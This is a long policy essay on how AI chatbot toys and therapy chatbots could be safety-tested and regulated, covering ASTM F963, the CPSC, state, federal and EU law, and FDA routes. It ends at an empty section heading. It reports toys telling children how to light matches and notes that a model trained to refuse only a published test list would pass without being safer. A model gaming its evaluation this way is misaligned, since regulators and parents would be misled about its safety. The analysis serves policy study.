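Most of the tests come from ASTM F963, a toy safety standard. A committee of ASTM International, a private standards organization, writes and revises it. Companies followed the standard voluntarily until a 2008 law made it mandatory. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for toys, describes this change in *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024), the rule that brought the current edition into force.

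ASTM International's *ASTM F963-23* (2023) applies to toys for children under 14, with different age limits for different hazards. It separates the hazards inherent in a toy from those in its construction. A child can fall off even a well-made riding toy, so the standard deals with the toy's sharp edges and exposed mechanisms instead. A bad reply from a talking bear is hard to classify as either kind of hazard. The maker could call it inherent in an open-ended conversational product, like falling off a riding toy, while a parent would probably call it a defect, like a sharp edge.

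The maker first decides what ages the toy is for, a step called age grading, because toys for younger children face stricter tests. It can't simply choose a convenient age, because the CPSC considers the advertising and what buyers commonly understand as well as the age on the box. The CPSC's rule on small parts also lists stuffed animals among products for children under 3. A company that designs the plush bear's conversation for ages 5 to 8 may therefore still have to make its eyes and nose safe for a two-year-old, though no rule requires the company to prepare for what a two-year-old might say to it.

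Next, the maker sends samples to an outside laboratory that the CPSC has accepted. The laboratory looks for hazards from a toy's construction, its normal use or, as ASTM International puts it, "a certain degree of abuse". For a toy meant for two-year-olds, the abuse includes four drops from three feet onto a hard floor and a 15-pound pull on any part a child could grip.

If the toy passes, the maker or importer issues a Children's Product Certificate, which lists the rules the toy meets and the laboratory that tested it. The CPSC doesn't approve the toy, and usually doesn't see it before it goes on sale, so the certificate's reliability depends on the laboratory's testing. Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman, said in February that the agency was revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that had issued falsified reports (Feldman (2026), in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*). He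 also announced that from July importers would have to file certificate data electronically before bringing in goods, but this requirement added no new tests.

The maker has to retest at regular intervals and after any material change, meaning one that could affect whether the toy meets the rules. Switching to a cheaper thread for sewing on the eyes is a material change, but switching to a new language model is not, because no rule in F963 concerns what a toy says. The toy's certificate would therefore remain valid after the model was replaced. Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that "the bear you buy in November may change by February."

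### The small-parts cylinder

The test for choking hazards uses a hollow cylinder 1.25 inches across, with a sloping floor that makes it 1 to 2.25 inches deep. The cylinder is about the size of the fully expanded throat of a child under three. The tester puts the toy into it without squeezing, and the toy fails if it fits entirely inside in any position. If it doesn't fit, the tester drops, twists and pulls the toy, then tries each piece that comes off. If a teddy bear's eye comes off and fits, for example, the bear is illegal to sell for children under 3.

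This works because the size of a part is a good guide to whether it can block a child's throat, so the tester doesn't need to know all the ways a bear's eye can end up in a child's mouth. An eye that holds at 15 pounds will also hold at five, so testers don't need to try gentler pulls. Any laboratory with the same cylinder should get the same result. If the factory keeps using the same thread, a few samples can represent a million bears.

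Designing a toy to pass the test also does no harm, because the only ways to pass are to make a part bigger or attach it more firmly, and both protect the child.

The cylinder still misses some hazards. A ball slightly too big for it can block a child's airway, so American law requires a wider gauge for balls. Strong magnets can perforate the intestines of a child who swallows them, and some materials swell inside the body. Standards now have separate rules for these hazards, and ASTM updated its requirements for expanding materials in its latest revision. Toy safety standards have grown by adding a test for each new kind of injury, which works when the injuries are visible and the toy's contribution to them is obvious.

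### Which chatbot hazards a laboratory could test

Some hazards of a talking bear would fit this system with little trouble.

| Hazard | Possible laboratory test | Would it work like the cylinder? |
|---|---|---|
| Very long conversations | Keep talking until the timer ends the session, and check the time | Yes |
| Recording a child when the microphone is off | Switch it off, speak, and monitor what the bear sends over the internet | Yes, for that version of the software |
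| A child believing that the bear is alive | Check that it regularly says it is a machine | Only for the reminder, not for what the child believes |
| Directions to dangerous objects | Ask a fixed list of questions | Partly |
| Sexual talk or dangerous encouragement in long conversations | Sample many long conversations | No, because the result is an estimated rate |
| Emotional dependence, or less time with other people | Compare children with and without the bear for a year | No |

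*AI in Toys* (2026), a summary by the Toy Association, the industry's trade group, describes a Washington State bill requiring chatbots to remind users every hour that they are talking to AI. A laboratory could easily check whether a toy bear gives this reminder, but a five-year-old who hears it may still believe that the bear is sad when left alone.

The most tempting addition to toy testing is a fixed list of questions. A laboratory could ask every toy the same 500 about knives, matches, pills and bleach, and fail any toy that gave directions. This would catch the worst products. The GoLabs panda would probably fail within minutes, since Daily Voice reports that it told PIRG's testers how to light a match.

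Passing a test made up of a list of questions would show much less about a talking bear's safety than passing the small-parts cylinder test. By the rule of three, 500 answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above about six in 1,000, and only for questions like those on the list. Two laboratories could also get different results from the same bear, because its replies to the same question vary.

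If the regulator publishes the list of 500 questions, a maker can train the bear to refuse them without making it any safer on other questions. Keeping the list secret would prevent this, but makers couldn't check their toys in advance and other laboratories couldn't repeat the test. A reasonable compromise, which many exam boards use, is to write a new secret list each year and publish the old ones. The list would then serve as a cheap first screen, and a toy that passed would still need the much larger random tests.

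### What the CPSC can regulate

In January 2026, three senators asked the CPSC what independent testing, if any, AI toys went through before sale, and what further authority the agency needed from Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* reproduces their letter. Feldman replied on February 13 that the agency was neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, according to *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

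Three days later he told the toy industry's annual fair that the CPSC "is not a content regulator". He excluded non-physical harm from the agency's authority, along with physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". A proximate cause is one close enough to an injury for the law to assign responsibility to it. If a toy bear's eye comes off and a child chokes on it, the bear is the proximate cause. If the bear explains how to light a match and a child is burned, the maker could blame the match, or the parent who left it within reach. But the bear operates by talking, so a lawyer for the CPSC could argue that its operation caused the burn and that the agency has authority over it.

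Feldman left room for that argument. He said the agency had clear authority over unreasonable risks of physical injury from toys, including toys with AI, and reminded makers that they must report harm. A future chairman could plausibly use existing law against toys that teach children to use matches. Applying it to sexual talk and dependence would be much harder. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and someone could argue that illness includes mental illness. Feldman says the term has meant physical injury throughout the agency's history, and that a wider reading would risk exceeding the limits Congress set.

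He also said that the agency's injury data had shown no evidence so far of AI in toys injuring children. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because hospital staff treating a burned child will record the match, but will record the bear only if somebody mentions what it said. The number of toys in use was also unclear. The senators had asked Feldman for it, and without it nobody can use the absence of reported injuries to set even a rough limit on the risk.

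### Three bills

Maryland legislators tried to fill the gap by proposing that makers assess AI toys before sale. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as House Bill 1261, would have required makers to describe each toy's foreseeable risks and their plans for reducing them. Makers would have repeated the assessment every year and after any significant change to the AI features, so a new language model could have triggered a new review. A panel in the attorney general's office would have audited the toys independently, and makers would have published their test results in plain language.

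The assessment had no pass mark, so a maker could have disclosed a serious risk, listed some weak guardrails and still sold the toy. A separate clause came close to zero tolerance. It banned AI toys from producing sexual, violent or "otherwise inappropriate" content, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and a mandatory recall. The bill also required a safe mode that would lock, reset or redirect the toy whenever it received "potentially harmful, unknown, or prohibited inputs". Unknown inputs are normal in open-ended conversation, so a toy that followed this clause literally would be in safe mode most of the time. The bill did not pass in the 2026 session, but its rule on reassessment after changes is worth copying.

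S. 5171, the federal bill that defines chatbots by open-ended conversation, would instead fund a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study would begin within six months of enactment and examine physical, mental, emotional and social injury at different stages of childhood, educational results, and how many families use parental controls. Within two years of enactment, the CPSC and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces children's privacy law, would have to send Congress a joint plan with recommendations on new laws, standards and periodic independent reviews of the toys, according to the U.S. Senate text.

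The bill sets a deadline for starting the study but not for finishing it, so the agencies might have to write their plan before they had the results. Even if a year-long trial began as soon as the study started, only six months of the two years would remain for analyzing the results and writing the plan. The timing works better for the states. If Congress enacted the bill in early 2027, the plan would arrive nearly two years before California's moratorium lapses, early enough for legislators there to use it.

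The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on August 5, 2026, according to *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The bill then had to pass the full Senate and the House, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed both when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

A simpler bill by Representative Blake Moore of Utah has the same deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To prohibit the manufacture and conveyance of certain products for children* (2026), drafted in April, would ban any children's toy or child care article with an AI chatbot, starting 180 days after enactment. It has no sunset date, study or exemption. Its definition covers any technology that uses AI or machine learning to hold interactive conversations, so it would probably include a tutor that stays within its curriculum, which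 S. 5171 exempts.

Moore's ban would avoid the dispute over the CPSC's authority because an inspector would only have to check whether a toy contained a chatbot, not judge a psychological harm. This test is as clear as the small-parts cylinder, but the cylinder measures something that makes a part dangerous. Checking for a chatbot wouldn't distinguish Kumma in November 2025 from the bear that passed PIRG's retest.

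### Europe's new toy law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace the 2009 toy directive on August 1, 2030, five months before California's moratorium lapses. Its general requirement is that toys must not present a risk to safety or health when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". Toys must keep meeting this requirement for as long as people can be expected to use them, so a maker can't rely only on how the bear behaved on the day of sale.

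According to the preamble, a maker's safety assessment should take account of any risk that digitally connected toys pose to mental health, where appropriate. The binding article on the assessment lists only chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards, though it also requires makers of toys with AI to consider children's particular vulnerabilities. A regulator could still argue that "health" in the general requirement includes mental health, and the preamble would support that reading.

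Makers carry out the assessment themselves. A maker can also certify its own toy if it has followed official European standards, known as harmonised standards, that cover every relevant safety requirement the assessment identifies. If no such standard covers one of the requirements, an outside body must examine the toy. If the plush bear's maker reports that children may become dependent on the bear, and no harmonised standard covers dependence, the maker would appear to need an outside examination. A maker that reported no such risk could certify its own bear. The rule therefore gives companies a reason not to look very hard for hazards, unless regulators check the assessments for missing ones.

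An outside examiner would have little to assess the bear against. The regulation has no specific requirements for AI hazards, because its drafters left those to the EU's AI Act. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which in toys means AI that serves as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed that term. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and being part of a regulated product isn't enough.

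The bear's maker could argue that its language model exists for play and so has no safety function. The separate filter that blocks dangerous replies clearly has one, so the filter might face the high-risk rules while the model that produces those replies does not. A regulator could respond that a model that tells children how to light matches endangers their health, whatever its maker intended. Until this is settled, a company may be tempted to leave out the filter or call it quality control. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will apply to products such as toys from August 2, 2028. The new toy law applies two years later. The AI Act also bans any AI system, high-risk or not, that exploits children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause them significant harm.

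The July amendment also contains a rule that toy regulators could borrow. It bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. It also bans systems not intended for this if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A similar rule for toys would ban a bear that testers could repeatedly get to give a lesson on matches, but wouldn't ban one for a single harmful reply in a billion. Someone would still have to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

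European governments will have less freedom than American states to impose a moratorium. Once the toy regulation applies, member states may not block compliant toys on health and safety grounds. National authorities can still act against a toy they find risky, and if they disagree about how to deal with it, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a whole category of toys. The Commission could also set conditions for letting the toys back on sale, which neither California nor New York has done.

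### Who might write the missing test

Feldman wants industry to write the standards. He praised ASTM's toy committee, where companies, consumer groups and technical experts work together, and pointed out that updates to F963 become mandatory. The process is fast compared with legislation. ASTM approved the 2023 edition in August 2023, and the CPSC published the rule adopting it in January 2024. If the committee added a test of whether a toy tells children where to find matches and knives, the test could become binding on every toy in the country without a vote in Congress, unless the CPSC objected. Given Feldman's view of the agency's authority, the CPSC would probably object to a test for emotional dependence.

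ASTM has so far taken a smaller step by revising F3463, a guide for internet-connected consumer products in general, to include AI. In ASTM International's *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard*, ASTM member Travis Norton said that makers should assess the safety of a product with AI before selling it. But a guide offers advice and doesn't specify what test result would make a toy fail.

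China may set standards sooner. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plans safety standards for AI toys to protect children's physical and mental health and their data, according to Yicai Global's *China to Promote AI Toys, Hike Safety Standards to Protect Kids*. The ministry also wants to promote the toys, so it has reasons to write a test they can pass. The test would still be useful elsewhere, since Chinese factories make many of the toys Americans buy and could build to one standard.

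The Toy Association is working with its member companies and outside lawyers on voluntary AI guidelines, which it says will be rigorous. Its *Statement on AI & Internet Connected Toys* notes that toys sold in the United States must meet more than 100 safety standards and tests for physical safety. The plush bear must meet them too, but they don't cover what it says. The child-safety groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay want independent testing before any sale, and would be unlikely to accept guidelines that companies write and apply to themselves. F963 was also voluntary once, so the guidelines could become the first draft of a stronger standard if ASTM's committee took them up and its consumer and medical members helped set the pass marks.

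Amazon may be the first to need such a test. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares the company's new approval process for AI toys to the screening it might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. A laboratory can quickly test whether a life jacket floats, but to approve an AI toy, Amazon's reviewers will have to choose which questions to ask, how many conversations to run and what failure rate to accept. If they publish those choices, toy makers will have the first standard they can try to meet.

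## How medical devices are shown to be safe, and what happened when chatbots applied

Toy makers certify their own products, so no US official has to decide whether a new toy is safe enough to sell. The FDA does make that decision for many medical devices, including some software. It now has to consider chatbots that offer therapy or help patients manage insulin.

### Intended use and reasonable assurance

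A device maker first states the product's *intended use*, meaning what it is for and who should use it. This determines what the maker has to show. An app intended to treat depression in adults needs evidence that it does so safely. A similar app sold as a way to unwind after work may not count as a medical device.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as elastic bandages, go on sale without a review. Riskier devices have three main routes to market.

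| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | Mostly class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, that resemble one already on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, called the *predicate* |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate | A set of controls, which the FDA then applies to later devices of that kind, is enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective |
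| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III devices, such as pacemakers | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective, usually according to clinical trials |

Under FDA regulations, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe if scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. Pacemakers can meet this standard even though a few will fail, because patients who need one are in more danger without it. The maker has to supply the evidence, and in 1992 the FDA restricted silicone breast implants because their makers had not supplied enough.

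Device makers usually organize their safety work around ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. The standard separates a hazard from the situation that exposes someone to it and from the harm that may follow. For example, if a therapy chatbot fails to notice that a user is suicidal, the user is in a hazardous situation but may still get help from a friend. The maker estimates how likely each step is and how severe the harm would be. As with a safety case, the maker should remove a hazard if it can and keep its estimates up to date after the device goes on sale. It should rely on warnings only as a last resort, after changing the design and adding protection.

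ISO 14971 leaves it to the maker to propose how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator can reject that limit. Following the standard would give the plush bear's maker an orderly way to estimate the bear's risks, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Software changes more often than pacemakers do. A maker normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety. It can instead ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results would count as a pass. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without asking again.

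Makers must also report, usually within 30 days, any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. A similar rule for toys could require the bear's maker to report that the bear had told a child how to use matches, even if the child never found any.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

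On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how to judge therapy chatbots. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices with AI, but no mental health device that used generative AI, which composes new text or images.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the imaginary product that the questions were about. A doctor would prescribe a chatbot built on an LLM to an adult with major depression who was not in therapy, and the patient would use it alone at home. The FDA asked what benefits and risks the committee expected, what evidence it would want before and after sale, and what the label should say. It then asked what would change if people could buy the chatbot without a prescription, if the chatbot diagnosed them, or if the patients were 21 or younger.

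The committee thought such a product could help people who can't get a therapist or won't see one. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that members wanted trials to exclude as few kinds of patient as possible and to measure daily functioning as well as symptoms. They also wanted to know how often the chatbot missed signs of danger. They thought testing should begin under a clinician's supervision, which would be relaxed in steps. But the summary sets no acceptable miss rate, so a company still could not tell whether missing one suicidal message in 100 would disqualify its chatbot.

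Committee members considered every non-prescription version much riskier. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials run with pediatric specialists, a design specific to each age group, strict limits on use, and continuous oversight by a clinician. They were strongly uncomfortable with young people using such a device without a prescription or without supervision. Parents can buy a talking bear without a prescription, and children use it without a clinician's supervision. The bear isn't meant to treat depression, but some of the committee's reasons, such as children's developing brains and the harms of too much screen time, don't depend on a diagnosis.

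Some of the discussion also applies to the guardrails a toy maker might choose. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association noted that people often ignore frequent alerts, which weakens a safety case that relies on messages to parents' phones. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminding users they are talking to a machine can't overcome their tendency to trust it, and that regulators may need to limit what the machine does.

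Speakers disagreed about whether monitoring a product after sale could make up for weak evidence beforehand. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. He also warned that a company could use the FDA's authorization as a defense when an injured customer seeks redress. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the development of a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, argued that models change so fast that developers themselves must test them continually, with the FDA auditing the process.

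### The FDA considers examining chatbots like doctors

The FDA returned to that dispute in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency acknowledged that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not work for these devices. The FDA asked for advice in the paper and did not set policy.

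Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that shows a patient a heart-risk score is less independent than one that tells the patient to go to an emergency room. The FDA recognizes that a chatbot may drift from the first kind of answer to the second within one conversation.

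The FDA is also considering a "competency-based" review, inspired by how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge, communication and safe behavior. The maker would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, perhaps by running the device silently alongside real care or by having clinicians grade its answers. Only some devices would need a full clinical trial.

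A competency test can assess a new doctor without covering every possible patient because examiners know from long experience that a doctor who can answer a sample of hard questions can usually answer similar ones. That assumption is weaker for an LLM. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the November committee that LLMs had outperformed physicians on licensing exams, yet failed to recognize impossible questions and answered them with high confidence. A competency test could therefore be only a first screen for the bear, like a fixed list of questions.

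The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. For very rare harms it may have little choice, because only a product with many users generates enough conversations to reveal them. The first users would then face a risk that nobody had measured. A depressed patient who can't find a therapist might reasonably accept that risk to get treatment, but a child has much less to gain from a talking toy bear.

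The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In September, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's list of documents "under construction" for the fiscal year included guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

### What the Therabot trial established

Jacobson's team made Therabot, the first generative AI therapy chatbot to go through a clinical trial. The team first trained models on peer-support forum posts and psychotherapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective. It then had experts write example conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy, a common treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

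*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of 210 US adults with major depression, generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms, then randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

The results, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, were good. Among participants with depression, Therabot users' scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by an average of 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 points for people on the waiting list. The other two groups also improved more with Therabot than without it. Users talked with it for more than six hours on average, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that they trusted it about as much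 as people trust a mental health professional.

Judging by the waiting-list group, more than two-fifths of the improvement in depression would probably have happened without Therabot. But people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, and some may feel worse for it, which can make the treatment look more effective than it is. The FDA's advisers thought waiting lists were not ideal for trials like this one. A better trial would compare Therabot with a human therapist or with an app that offered conversation but no therapy.

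Therabot also had human help. Jacobson told the FDA's committee that his team monitored all messages in near real time. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The 106 users talked for about 640 hours in total, so staff corrected Therabot about once every 50 hours of conversation.

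The million plush bears would have three million ten-minute conversations a day, or 500,000 hours of talk. At Therabot's rate, staff would have to correct them 10,000 times a day. The bears' conversations should be easier than therapy, so they might need far fewer corrections, but someone would still have to read all three million transcripts to find the replies that needed correcting. At a minute each, that would take more than 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The trial is therefore evidence about a chatbot monitored by attentive staff, and a toy maker couldn't afford to hire enough people to monitor the bears the same way.

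A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the 106 users had come to serious harm, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, or 28,000 people among a million users. Depressed people also come to harm without chatbots, so researchers would have to compare people who use the chatbot with people who don't. Suppose 1% of patients attempted suicide in a year without the chatbot and 1.5% with it. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

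### A language model that doesn't choose the dose

Accounts conflict on whether the FDA has ever cleared a product built on an LLM. UpDoc, a California company, advertises its diabetes app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025. But in September 2026 a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any device with generative AI.

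UpDoc's intended use may explain the disagreement. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes prescription software that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing it. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and a calculator applies the doctor's rules. Steptoe says the LLM handles the conversation but doesn't choose the dose.

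The FDA could therefore compare UpDoc with an earlier insulin calculator that patients used with a keypad. The documents released by the FDA (2025) describe voice and chat as new ways to enter data and don't mention an LLM. The review took 85 days and required no clinical trial. UpDoc instead submitted tests of the software, its security, and whether patients and doctors could use it correctly.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA reviews, argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the main remaining danger is that the LLM will pass on the wrong facts. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 115 and the app records 150, the calculator will correctly apply the doctor's rules to the wrong number. By default, UpDoc limits each dose change to 20%, which would prevent some of the harm. If a patient mentions a symptom that isn't in the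 treatment plan, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Locking makes sense in an app with a single purpose, but in a talking bear it would have the same problem as the safe mode in Maryland's bill.

UpDoc's change control plan depends on the same narrow design. The company may add new insulins, languages and ways of entering data without another review, but the same information must always produce the same dose, and every test must pass. A company can require a 100% pass rate when each question has one right answer. The bear's maker would need an agreed failure rate and a large new test after each change. UpDoc's plan also doesn't mention replacing the LLM, the change that matters most for the bear.

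In Europe, a German company obtained certification in 2025 for Prof. Valmed, which uses an LLM to answer medical questions from a collection of vetted documents. It is intended for health professionals, who can check an answer before acting on it, whereas UpDoc restricted what the model does. The maker of a bear for five-year-olds can't rely on expert users, so it could copy only UpDoc's approach and would have to give up open conversation.

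### Woebot's closure and the wellness exemption

Woebot, a therapy chatbot that about 1.5 million people had used, closed in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that it closed largely because meeting the FDA's requirements was expensive and difficult. She also said the agency had not worked out how to handle LLMs. Woebot's replies came mostly from scripts that people had written and reviewed, so it should have been easier to assess than an LLM.

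The closure shows that the process can be too expensive for a well-known company, though Darcy had an interest in blaming the regulator, and Woebot also had to compete with free general chatbots. But in October 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription phone app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as lack of motivation. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the app's maker, Click Therapeutics, had results from a phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually comes last before approval. Patients use the app alongside care from a clinician. A company can meet the FDA's requirements if it has a narrow claim and enough money to test it.

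Many companies avoid the requirements by making no medical claim. The FDA generally leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone, such as apps for managing everyday stress. Slingshot AI sells a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems. Its psychologist Thomas Hull told the FDA's committee that such products can remain low-risk under existing rules. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they should also get professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, replied that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable person with a mild problem may quickly fall into crisis.

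Zuckerman's objection is strong for open-ended products because users decide what to tell a chatbot, whatever purpose the company chose for it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* found that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the FDA doesn't regulate most AI mental health tools. Most of these young people were therefore probably not using a medical device.

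The plush bear would also fall outside the device rules, because its intended use is play. It would need the FDA's permission if the maker advertised it as a treatment for childhood anxiety, but not if the maker made no such claim and anxious children confided in it anyway. A toy law modeled on the device rules would therefore have to consider how children actually use a bear as well as what the maker claims about it.

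### Letting a few people use it first

The FDA has begun to let some companies gather evidence from real use before they seek authorization. In its TEMPO pilot, the agency agrees not to enforce certain rules for devices that treat patients in a Medicare program for chronic conditions. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company must submit a plan for reducing risks and collecting data, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization later. The agency expects to admit up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine, and excludes devices that could pose a serious risk.

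Limbic, one of the first four participants, makes Unpacked, which provides therapy in 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes the precautions. Clinicians supervise every patient and can take over the treatment. People with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders can't take part. One set of programs checks what the patient says before it reaches the LLM, and another checks the LLM's reply before the patient hears it.

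Limbic's published tests show how hard this checking is. Its detector for suicidal thoughts and threats to others scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three in ten cases. If Limbic tuned it to catch 95% of cases and the score stayed the same, nearly half of its alarms would be false. Clinicians can deal with false alarms, and they may catch some of the missed cases. The bear's safety case needed a filter that blocks 199 of every 200 severe replies, with no clinician as a backup. That is a large gap, though the comparison is rough because Limbic's detector reads patients' messages instead of replies.

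Limbic also ran a randomized study in which 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an LLM alone, or the same LLM with Limbic's checks. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the transcripts and gave the LLM with checks the highest scores for competence. The study did not measure whether anyone got better, and the volunteers had said they were not at risk of harming themselves.

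Limbic tried four LLMs, and their competence scores varied less with Limbic's checks than without them. This is useful evidence for any maker whose supplier may retire a model. But competence scores can't show that dangerous replies were equally rare with each model. Limbic also had a model rate 19,674 conversations from real users of its other products. Even if people had read all of them and found no severe failure, that would rule out only severe failure rates above about one in 6,600 conversations.

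Utah is trying a similar approach with prescriptions. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. The table assumes one prescription per patient. For the last stage, it also assumes a weekly sample of 20, a number chosen here only for illustration.

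| Stage | What a physician does | Highest error rate consistent with no errors so far, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every prescription afterward | 0.6%, from all 500 |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | 0.2% after a year, from 1,540 reviewed prescriptions |

An error here means a prescription the physician would not have approved. In the first stage, the physician can count these errors before they reach patients. Even if the physician finds none, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, so as many as 12 of the next 400 patients could receive a bad prescription before anyone reviewed it. Utah can reasonably accept this risk because the AI can prescribe only skin treatments, which limits the harm a mistake could do, but the same risk would be much harder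 to justify for insulin.

The weekly sample is better at catching a sudden change than a rare fault. If an update made one prescription in ten wrong, the first week's sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including an error. If the error rate were one in 200, the physician would typically need about ten weeks to see one. The bounds also assume that the physician recognizes every error and that Nolla doesn't change the AI, so the count should start again if Nolla does change it.

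The bear could go through similar stages, but they would have to be far larger. If 100 bears went a year without a severe failure, a million could still have up to 30,000 a year. With 500 bears, that falls to 6,000. To support the earlier limit of ten a year, the maker would need about 300,000 bears to go a year without a severe failure. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if conversations were independent. Utah's first two stages would be enough to catch a bear like the original Kumma, but would miss faults that matter only across a million homes.

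### What a toy regulator could borrow

De Novo is the most useful of the FDA's routes for a toy regulator to copy. The first maker able to show that its bear was safe would submit its evidence, and the regulator would write down the controls that made the bear acceptable. Later makers would know what they had to match. The 510(k) route would be a poor way to start because it compares a new product with one already on the market, and the obvious comparison is Hello Barbie, whose replies were scripted.

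A change control plan would also suit toys. The maker could add stories or a new voice after agreed tests, but would need permission to replace the language model. Two speakers from MIT suggested to the FDA's committee requiring makers of mental health chatbots to give independent researchers direct access for testing, including in simulated crises. For toys, this would let groups like PIRG run thousands of conversations with the current version instead of buying one bear and talking to it for an afternoon.

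The balance of benefit and risk is harder to apply to the bear, because the bear has no medical benefit. Taken literally, the FDA's standard would reject any bear that posed a risk to health. A toy regulator would have to decide whether fun and learning vocabulary count as benefits, or set a fixed limit on severe failures, as regulators do for aircraft. A fixed limit is simpler for acute harms such as burns, because few parents would accept a higher risk of them in exchange for better stories.

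There is also no doctor to decide which children should have a toy. Limbic can turn away people with suicidal thoughts, and UpDoc's patients need a prescription. A toy shop can't check whether a child is lonely, and the parents of lonely children may be the most likely to buy a talking bear. The maker couldn't keep these children away from the bear once it was on sale, so its trials would have to include them from the start, with a clinician watching.

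## The argument that safety conditions are unfalsifiable

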